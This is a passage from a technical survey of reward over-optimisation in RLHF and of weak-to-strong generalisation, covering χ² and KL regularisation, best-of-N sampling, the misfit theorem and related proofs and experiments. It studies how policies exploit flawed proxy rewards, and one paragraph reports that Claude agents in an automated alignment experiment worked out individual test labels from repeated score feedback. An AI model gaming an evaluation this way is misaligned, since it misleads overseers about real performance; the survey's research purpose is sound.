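Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the average proxy reward minus σ√(1 − r²) · √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In this example, the policy that maximises this objective answers A 96% of the time and C 4%, which gives a true reward of 0.92. With a KL penalty, no choice of β gives a true reward above about 0.45, because a penalty weak enough to eliminate B also allows C.

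In tasks with many steps, developers also have to choose what to limit. RLHF usually limits the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Small changes to those probabilities can add up and lead to very different states, so Laidlaw and colleagues limit the divergence between the policies' visit counts instead. They prove that limiting the divergence in action probabilities gives almost no general guarantee. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two approaches are equivalent.

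They tested both on five tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy could stay close to the reference policy's doses while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true rewards for this task and for a language-model task, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Language model |
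|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| No limit | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| KL limit on actions | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| χ² limit on actions | −74.8 | 16.9 |
| KL limit on visit counts | −48.9 | Same as for actions |
| χ² limit on visit counts | −47.6 | Same as for actions |

The results support the theoretical case for using visit counts more clearly than the case for using χ². They also show each method's best case, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer couldn't observe that reward.

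Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give another χ² bound, which uses the proxy's error instead of its correlation. A policy's average proxy and true rewards differ by at most √(1 + χ²) times the proxy's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. In the example, that error is 0.126. If the policy always answers C, the bound is 31.6 × 0.126 = 4, which is exactly the difference between C's proxy reward of 3 and its true reward of −1.

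### How many responses best-of-N should draw

Best-of-N limits divergence automatically, since it can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was. But the limit loosens as N grows. In the same example, drawing more responses first helps by finding A and then hurts by finding C:

| N | Chance of drawing C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
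| 4 | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 2% | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.26 | −0.26 |

Beyond about 512 draws, best-of-N does worse than a single draw.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same two effects. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, R the range of rewards and C the coverage of the policy that the developer wants to match. Apart from constants, and for N large enough relative to C, the regret is at most

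R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

The first term covers the risk that none of the draws is good enough, and the second covers the risk of choosing an overrated response. Setting N to balance them gives regret that shrinks as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general, even though the best achievable regret is proportional to ε√C. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε. The gap disappears when the desired policy never makes any single response much more likely than the reference policy does, for example when it chooses evenly among all correct answers.

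As a developer optimises a proxy reward harder, the true reward can rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues also identified cases where it keeps rising, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. A developer who sees only the proxy can't tell which case applies or where the true reward peaks.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of sampling from the degree of caution. It aims for the policy

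π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ, not exponentially as under a KL penalty. The algorithm uses N draws to estimate λ. It then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to the last factor in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts.

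Extra draws only bring the result closer to this fixed policy, so the regret bound doesn't get worse as N grows. With the theorem's β, the policy in the example gives answer A 96% of the time and answer C 4%. Its true reward is 0.92, slightly below the 0.95 from best-of-20, but doesn't collapse at 1,000 draws. The regret matches the best achievable rate, although choosing β this way requires knowing both ε and C.

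The experiments broadly agree. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from a small language model on school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the new method with its best β raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. This fits the theory, which predicts that well-tuned best-of-N should be nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they were here.

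### Separating good updates from bad ones

AISI asked whether theorists can split policy gradients into value-improving and Goodharting parts. The early-stopping test comes close to doing this for whole updates. An update that passes can't lower the true reward, as long as the bound on θ is correct. But an update that fails isn't necessarily Goodharting. In the first example, moving probability from A to B fails the test, even though it would raise the true reward if the proxy were right.

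Policy gradients are linear in the reward, so the correlation proof's split of the proxy into r · z + e also splits the proxy's gradient exactly into two parts. A small step along the first part raises the true reward whenever that part isn't zero. A step along the second may raise or lower the true reward, so the second part isn't purely Goodharting. A developer can't compute either part without knowing the true reward.

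The second half of AISI's question, how far proxy and true reward can drift apart in the long run, has a better answer. Under Tang and colleagues' bound, the average gap stays within twice the proxy's root-mean-square error as long as χ² is at most 3, however many updates training makes. The bound allows more drift as χ² grows, so a system that has to move far from its reference policy needs new feedback on its new behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their test to decide when to collect that feedback. When an update fails the test, the developer would gather more information about the true reward and narrow θ before continuing.

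## When a student outperforms its weak supervisor, and whether this can be known

All guarantees for learned rewards require feedback that carries some information about the true reward. As AI systems improve, people may be unable to judge some of their work. OpenAI's example is a million lines of complicated code in a programming language the system invented. People could still label easier tasks, or label the hard ones badly. OpenAI asks whether we can understand and control what a strong model learns from such labels.

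### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question by replacing the person with a small language model. Their design has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
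3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the student recovers half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size. In reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of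 the three to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Changes to the training helped on some tasks. One change added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels, helped on chess but not on reward modelling.

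A student that perfectly fitted unlimited labels from its weak supervisor would copy every mistake and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later, larger studies with the same pattern, in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

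Burns and colleagues also named two ways in which the real problem may be harder than in their experiments. Future models will probably have detailed representations of how people judge things, which could make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors. The large models' pretraining text also included human-level work on the tasks tested, whereas no examples of superhuman work exist to train future models on.

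### Measuring the gain on newer models

The performance gap recovered can be high even when the student learns almost nothing from its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports results for OLMo2 models on five question-answering benchmarks. The supervisor, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 43.1%. The student, with 13 billion, averaged 73.8% before any extra training, 74.7% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels. By the 2023 measure, the student recovered 83% of the gap, but it would have recovered 81% without the extra training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the student's accuracy before that training, which gives a recovery of 12%.

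The measure also becomes erratic when the ceiling's accuracy is close to the supervisor's. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, which is the result a gain of 1.23 percentage points would give if the gap were 0.08 points. On a different dataset about harmlessness, the same student was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor. Le and colleagues found that gains on the training dataset often failed to carry over to others. Keeping the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model helped in most comparisons, though in one case the student was still 2.61 points below its supervisor.

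Anthropic published another experiment on preference data in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97% in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

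The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score based on true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, and some agents worked out individual labels from changes in the score. The experiment therefore shows that good methods exist for these two models, but not that someone without true labels could identify them.

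### The misfit theorem

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor with 70%, can reach 75%. On yes-or-no questions, the student gains one correct answer over the supervisor each time it overrides a wrong label and loses one each time it overrides a right label. If it disagrees with the supervisor on 11 questions in 100 and is right on 8 of them, its accuracy is 70 + 8 − 3 = 75%. If it were wrong on all 11, its accuracy would be 59%. We therefore can't tell the gain from the amount of disagreement unless something ensures that the student disagrees where the supervisor is wrong.

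Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions that ensure this when the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error. Let f be the truth, w the supervisor's predictions, and s the student's. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average squared difference between two functions. The student picks the function in its class that is closest to w, so ‖s − w‖² is the misfit. The theorem requires two conditions:

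- **Convexity.** Any weighted average of two functions in the student's class is also in the class. This holds if training changes only the last linear layer of a network.
- **Realizability.** The truth f is in the student's class.

Then

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖w − f‖² − ‖s − w‖².

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The theorem makes no assumption about how the supervisor produced its labels.

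With two inputs, we can draw each pair of predictions as a point in the plane. We add up the squared errors instead of averaging them. The student can predict any number for the first input but only 0 for the second, so its class is the horizontal axis. Suppose the truth is (2, 0) and the supervisor's labels are (3, 2), which have an error of 1 + 4 = 5. The student learns the point on the axis closest to these labels, which is (3, 0). Its error is 1 and the misfit is 4, so it improves on its supervisor by exactly the misfit. The student copies the supervisor's mistake on the first input but not the one on the second, where it can only predict 0.

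The proof starts by expanding the supervisor's error:

‖w − f‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − f⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average of the product of a and b. The theorem follows if the last term isn't negative. Move a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. By convexity, the new function is still in the class, so it can't be closer to w than s is. Its squared distance from w is

‖w − s‖² + 2t⟨w − s, s − f⟩ + t²‖s − f‖².

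If the middle term were negative, the new function would be closer to w for small t, because the t² term is then negligible. So the middle term can't be negative, which completes the proof.

If the class is not convex, the step towards f may leave it. For example, a student that can output only 0 or 4 will output 4 if the supervisor outputs 2.1. If the truth is 0, the student's squared error is 16, while the supervisor's is 4.41.

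### What realizability contributes

The other condition matters just as much. In the plane, we can move the truth off the axis while the supervisor's labels stay at (3, 2) and the student at (3, 0):

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 10 | −8 | 4 |
| (2, −1) | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

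A developer without true labels could not tell the rows apart. The misfit equals the gain only in the first row, where the student can represent the truth. In the third row, the supervisor was nearly right about the second input, and the student discarded useful information.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the truth lies outside the class and the student trains on n labels. It adds an error term proportional to √ε, where ε is the squared distance from the truth to the closest function in the class. This term can be substantial even when ε is small. If the truth is (2, 0.1), ε is 0.01, but the gain falls from 4 to 3.6. Two further terms shrink as the fourth root of 1/n, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

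In experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. But when Charikar and colleagues gave both models very little pretraining data, the larger model learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine which model should count as strong.

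### Classification and non-convex classes

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of losses. Each is defined by a convex curve and measures how far the curve at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another. The curve x² gives squared error, and another curve gives KL divergence. KL divergence differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only by an amount the student can't affect.

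For a convex class that contains the true probabilities, the result has the same form as before:

KL(f ‖ s) ≤ KL(f ‖ w) − KL(s ‖ w),

with each term averaged over inputs. The student must minimise KL(s ‖ w), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(w ‖ s). For example, let the true probability of "yes" be 70% on two questions that the student can't tell apart, and let the supervisor give 90% and 60%. Minimising KL(s ‖ w) leads the student to answer 79% on both. The supervisor's divergence from the truth is 0.09, the student's is 0.02 and the misfit is 0.07. Ordinary training would lead to 75%, which happens to be even closer to the truth, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

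Standard classifiers don't form a convex class, even if only the last layer is trainable. That layer turns a weighted sum of features into a probability through the logistic curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train k final layers together and take a weighted average of their probabilities. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks as 1/√k, so quadrupling k halves it, provided no probability is too close to 0 or 1. If the supervisor's function is in the student's class, the student reproduces it, and both misfit and gain are zero.

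Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with k = 100, using GPT-2 to supervise larger models from the same family on four language datasets. The students always had lower loss than the supervisor, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. The main reason seems to be that even students trained on the true labels couldn't fit them. When they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best such student, which makes the task realizable, gain and misfit matched much better. The theorem guarantees lower loss but not higher accuracy.

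### A guarantee on average over supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor realizability. They treat the supervisor and the student as random, since both depend on the training data and on chance events in training, and they average over all possible runs. For squared error, their bound is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2 · A · B,

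where A is the student's root-mean-square error. B is the root-mean-square distance between the student and the average supervisor that could have produced it. The extra term comes from the product ⟨w − s, s − f⟩ in the earlier proof. For a given student, we can replace w with its average over the supervisors that lead to that student. If this average equals s, the product vanishes.

Suppose the supervisor's labels in the plane are (3, 2) in half of the training runs and (3, −2) in the other half. The student learns (3, 0) either way, which is the average supervisor, so B is 0. If the truth is (2, 3), the supervisor's error is 2 or 26, with an average of 14. The student's error is 10, so the average gain is 4, which equals the misfit even though the truth lies outside the class. But a developer has only one supervisor, and if its labels are (3, 2), the student's error is 8 higher than the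 supervisor's.

If the supervisor doesn't vary between runs, the average supervisor is the supervisor itself and B is the square root of the misfit, so the bound no longer guarantees a gain. Xu and colleagues prove that in one model of linear regression, as the student grows, B shrinks to zero while the misfit stays positive, which is one reason a larger student might help. They also suggest training on the combined labels of several supervisors to approximate the average supervisor.

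### Choosing among weak supervisors

A developer could use the misfit theorem to choose between supervisors by training a student on each one's labels, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error, and keeping the student with the lowest result. Charikar and colleagues tried this with eight supervisors on three molecular datasets. The method picked the best student on two of them, but on the third it picked one with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. Some of the computed upper limits on the student's error were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the additional error terms in the theorem must have been large. The method also requires the supervisor's error, which a developer can't measure without true labels.

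Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse the choice in much more detail. They assume squared error and a linear student, so training on a blend of several supervisors' labels gives the same blend of the students each would have produced alone. A network in which only the last layer is trained fits this description if the training settings don't depend on the labels, but a whole network trained in the ordinary way does not.

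When the student picks the closest function in a linear class, as in the plane, the gain is exactly

(squared size of the supervisor's error outside the class) − (squared size of the truth outside the class).

If the truth is at (2, 3) and the labels are at (3, 2), the supervisor's error outside the class is 1 and the truth is 3 away from the axis, so the gain is 1 − 3² = −8.

The student inherits whatever error lies inside the class, so the most accurate supervisor need not be the most useful one. Put the truth back at (2, 0) and add a second supervisor with labels (4, 0):

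| Labels | Error of the labels | Error of the student |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor, (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Second supervisor, (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 40% first, 60% second, (3.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | 2.56 |

The blend in the last row has the lowest label error, but the student does best with the least accurate labels. Li and Cai proved that choosing weights by label accuracy can make the student's avoidable error larger than the optimum by any factor. Even someone who knows the size of each supervisor's errors and how they correlate can't determine the best weights without also knowing which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai cite *Great Models Think Alike*, which compared 12 pairs of models, as evidence that real gains also depend on how the student's knowledge complements the supervisor's.

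### What unlabeled data can't reveal

A developer might hope to solve this problem with more data, by collecting every supervisor's predictions on unlimited inputs and training as many students as needed. Li and Cai constructed two worlds in which all of this would look the same, but the right decisions are opposite. Each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The two supervisors predict

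2u + z + v and −2u + z − v,

so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. In one world the truth is u/2 + v, and in the other it is −u/2 − v.

| | Truth u/2 + v | Truth −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Best weight on the first supervisor | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The results are reversed for the second supervisor. A developer with only the first supervisor should use its predictions directly in the first world and train a student on them in the second. Without true labels, no method can identify which world the developer is in more reliably than a coin toss. The best way to blend the two supervisors is to weight them equally, which adds 0.25 to the student's error in either world.

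Whether the student beats its supervisor depends on how the truth varies with v, which the student can't represent, while the best weights depend on how the truth varies with u, which it can. Knowing that the student can represent the truth would therefore settle whether it beats its supervisor, but might not settle which weights are best.

### How many clean labels are needed

Clean labels are true labels, possibly with random noise, on a sample of inputs. They can supply the information the developer lacks because there is little of it. For the first supervisor, the gain equals 1 − 2M, where M is the average of the truth multiplied by v, and M is the only part the developer can't compute from the predictions alone. M is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. If the noise in each clean label has a standard deviation of 1, about 14 labels are enough to recognise with 95% confidence that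 the gain in the first world is negative.

In general, the number of labels needed to tell whether the student beats its supervisor grows with the noise variance and with 1/(gain)². Checking many supervisors at once does not always require more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors when they all depended on the same unknown average. When each depended on a separate average, the number of labels rose from 175 to 749 as the number of supervisors increased.

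Choosing the weights has a different cost. After n clean labels, the student's expected error exceeds that of the best blend by at most

V · d/n.

Here V is an upper limit on the average squared size of what the clean labels still have to explain, including noise. The number of independent differences between the candidate students that the developer can't yet judge is d, which is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With V = 1 and five supervisors, 400 clean labels bring the excess down to 0.01, whether the student's representation has 10 features or 10,000. Li and Cai proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the developer knows exactly how each supervisor learned from the truth, d can be smaller, even zero, but unlabeled data can't confirm such knowledge.

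A developer could instead ignore the supervisors and train the student on the clean labels alone. The error isn't limited by the quality of the best blend, but it grows with the effective number of features that matter for the task, which is usually far larger than d. Li and Cai estimate when the supervisors are worth using for normally distributed data. With 1,000 effective features, d = 4, a noise variance of 1 and a remaining error of 0.5 in the best blend, they help only if the developer has fewer than about 2,000 clean labels. The experiments all use artificial data, so it isn't known how well such estimates would hold for language models.

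Randomly chosen clean labels can also miss rare inputs that matter, just as a random test of a reward model can miss rare responses, and more unlabeled data wouldn't help.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use clean labels from a different task to train a small network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer is correct. For question answering, this network learns from labelled questions in one benchmark and then selects the labels most likely to be correct in five others. The OLMo2 student that reached 74.7% when trained on unselected labels reached 80.9% when trained on selected ones, close to the 81.2% from true labels. Across eight pairs of models, training on selected labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels in five, better in one and worse in two. The method became less reliable when the task changed format,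 for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It depends on the supervisor's mistakes producing similar activations on both tasks, and checking this on a new task requires clean labels from that task.

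## Why a student discards some errors and copies others

A student becomes more accurate than its supervisor only if it follows the supervisor's correct labels more closely than the incorrect ones. The misfit theorem quantifies the gain but doesn't show which mistakes the student will drop. In other theories, that depends on how the data are arranged, what the student can represent, when its training stops and what it learned in pretraining.

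### Neighbours that outvote a wrong label

Similar inputs usually have the same true label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) builds a theory on this. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same label to the input and all its neighbours.

Suppose a supervisor labels ten positive film reviews and makes only one mistake, marking review 10 as negative. Reviews 7, 8 and 9 are paraphrases of review 10, so a robust student has to give these four the same label. The student disagrees with the supervisor on three reviews if it calls them negative, but on only one if it calls them positive. Training therefore favours "positive", and the student gets all ten right.

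Now suppose the supervisor wrongly marks reviews 8, 9 and 10 as negative, and these three are paraphrases only of one another. A robust student can match all ten of the supervisor's labels, so it copies the three errors and ends up with the same 30% error rate.

Lang and colleagues measure this difference with a number c, called the expansion. The definition covers every set of correctly labelled inputs that contains more than a share q of them and that some possible student would get right and be robust on. If such a set contains a share p of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include at least a share c times p of the wrongly labelled ones. In the first example, with q equal to two thirds, the set must contain more than six of the nine correctly labelled reviews. It therefore includes review 7, 8 or 9, so review 10 is among its neighbours and c is 1. In the second example,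 c is 0.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate and D the rate at which the student disagrees with it. When there are two possible labels,

student's error = α + D − 2 · (share of inputs where the student corrects the supervisor).

Expansion forces some corrections, because a robust student that is right about a correctly labelled review must also be right about its wrongly labelled neighbours. For a student that is robust everywhere and whose disagreement D is not too large, the resulting bound is

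student's error ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1))/(1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

This gives 0% in the first example and 30% in the second. Another version requires the student only to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, but it assumes a stricter form of expansion.

The same reasoning covers inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled. If a robust student is wrong about one of these, it is also wrong about that input's correctly labelled neighbours, which increases D. With c = 1 between the unlabelled inputs and both kinds of labelled ones, the student's error on unlabelled inputs is at most (D − α)/(1 − 2α) or q, whichever is larger. If the supervisor has 10% error and the student disagrees with it 14% of the time, the formula gives 5%.

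These guarantees depend on the student as well as the data. Lang and colleagues used a crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can match this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, so it copies every mistake and learns nothing about the unlabeled reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The errors in the table are the worst of five runs.

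| | Truly negative reviews | Truly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve on the supervisor for negative reviews and might not for positive ones. But measuring the expansion required true labels, and the heuristic search for the set with the lowest expansion could have missed it.

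### Errors the student can't express

Robustness prevents a student from fitting wrong labels, but a large network can also fit them perfectly in training and still ignore them on new inputs. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) explain how this happens when training changes only the student's last layer. The rest of the network stays fixed and turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation. They assume that the representation splits into a principal part, whose statistics are nearly the same in the training sample as in the whole population, and a remainder. When the remainder is almost unrelated from one input to the next, the student can use it to memorise individual labels but not to predict new ones.

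Let y be the list of true labels for n training inputs. Let P_w keep the part of any list of labels that the supervisor can express through its principal representation, and let P_s do the same for the student. Both also allow for regularisation, which shrinks the fitted weights. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels is approximately

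‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n.

Here (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor gets wrong, and P_s keeps the part of it that the student can express.

In one of the paper's examples, the true label y has mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor sees only √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ, where ζ is independent noise with the same variance. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which has an error of 0.4, with 0.16 from understating y and 0.24 from the noise. The student's principal representation contains y but not ζ, so the student learns to predict 0.6y and has an error of 0.16, even if it matches all the supervisor's noisy labels in training. If y were a reward, the student would still rank responses correctly, because 0.6y puts them in the same order as y.

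In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) study classification by a student that memorises a supervisor's labels, which are barely better than chance. They prove that the student generalises well in one range of conditions and guesses at random in another.

Xue and colleagues also tested their theory on language models. For labels of a given size, the largest possible value of ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖ depends only on the two models' representations, so it can be estimated without labels. In one test, 22 models supervised a stronger one on ethics questions, again with only a last layer to train. In another, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B on three text tasks, and training changed the whole network. In both tests, the estimate correlated strongly with the student's error. Among the smaller supervisors in the Qwen test, it predicted the student's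 error much better than model size did.

A correlation of this kind can help a developer choose a supervisor, but it doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform the supervisor. The two worlds that Li and Cai constructed would give identical estimates, although the student beats its supervisor in only one of them.

### Why it helps if the two models differ

A supervisor can also make mistakes because it learned from a small number of noisy labels. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study how much of this noise reaches the student. Their measure of a model's complexity is its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features in its representation that matter for the task. Let d_w and d_s be the intrinsic dimensions of the supervisor and the student, and let k measure how far their features overlap. The supervisor learns from n true labels with noise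 variance σ², and the student from N of the supervisor's labels. For normally distributed features, the errors due to noise are

supervisor: σ² · d_w/(n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² · (k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k))/(n − d_w − 1).

The student copies the noise in the shared features in full, however large N is. Noise in the supervisor's other features looks random to the student, so it averages out as N grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make, where the supervisor might rely on the car's shape and the student on its logo. The supervisor's mistakes about shapes then have little to do with logos, so the student treats them as random errors.

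With d_w = 200, d_s = 100, n = 1,201, N = 10,000 and σ² = 1, the supervisor's error is 0.2. The student's error is lower, at 0.012 if the overlap is 10 and 0.0911 if it is 90. But training the strong model directly on the 1,201 true labels would give an error of 0.0909, so with an overlap of 90 the supervisor's extra labels would not help. Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with these dimensions.

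The theory assumes that both models can represent the task almost perfectly and that noise causes most of the error. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise until it no longer dominated, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. When image models estimated people's ages from real photographs, less overlap generally went with larger gains. Dong and colleagues point out that *Great Models Think Alike* similarly found smaller gains for language models when the two models were more alike.

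### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student that can represent all of its supervisor's mistakes may still learn the truth before it learns the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), both models are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, and the student differs from the supervisor only in having many more units. The supervisor learns from true labels until only its small size limits its accuracy. The student then trains on the supervisor's predictions and stops early.

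Such a student learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern with speed ψ. Suppose the truth is a single pattern with squared size 1 and speed 1, and the supervisor's squared error is 0.1. A least-squares fit is perpendicular to its own error, so the supervisor's predictions must consist of 0.9 times the truth plus other patterns with a total squared size of 0.09. If these other patterns all have speed 0.01, the student's error changes as follows:

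| Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 |

At time 5 the student has learned almost all of the true pattern and very little of the rest. With unlimited training it copies the supervisor exactly.

The student can never recover the tenth of the truth that is missing from the supervisor's predictions, so its error can't fall below 0.1² = 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues proved a more general limit of this kind. In their setting, the student's error is at least on the order of the supervisor's error squared, with errors scaled so that always predicting 0 has an error of 1. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor with an error of 0.5 can't produce a student with an error below 0.25. The example from Xue and colleagues follows the same relationship, since 0.16 is 0.4².

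*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) shows that an infinitely wide student can reach this limit. The result holds for networks with the common ReLU activation when the truth is a single pattern of fixed complexity. For example, if the pattern is quadratic in 100 dimensions, a supervisor with 100,000 units has an error of around 0.1 and the student has an error of around 0.01, ignoring constants. With 10,000 units or fewer, the supervisor learns too little for the student to improve on it by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that the random features behave as if they were Gaussian, which simulations support.

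The gain can be smaller when the truth combines several patterns. If the student learns one of them slowly, it must stop before learning that pattern or continue and pick up more of the supervisor's errors. The best stopping time also depends on the complexity of the truth and the size of the supervisor's error, so a developer can't calculate it from the supervisor's labels alone.

Other forms of regularisation help too, not just early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) penalises large weights and finds that the student's error can follow a better scaling law than the supervisor's. For classification, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with enough data, there is a stopping time at which the student matches every correct training label and none of the flipped ones. The student is a small convolutional network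 whose features change during training.

These theorems concern much simpler systems than language models, and the evidence from language models is indirect. Burns and colleagues saw the accuracy of reward models rise and then fall, which is what the theory predicts if the models learn the supervisor's errors later than the truth.

### What pretraining contributes

Most of these theories assume the student's features stay fixed, but training on a supervisor's labels usually changes them. Two papers from May 2026 study how features learned in pretraining help.

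*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student reward model, a two-layer network learning a true reward made up of several tasks. Each prompt-response pair is a list of d numbers, and each task depends on a single direction θ in this d-dimensional space. For each task, the student has learned from pretraining an s-dimensional subspace that contains θ, but not θ itself. The supervisor is a smaller two-layer network that specialises in one task and nearly knows its direction. The student generates examples that lie almost entirely in that task's subspace and takes one gradient step per example, using a transformed version of the supervisor's score.

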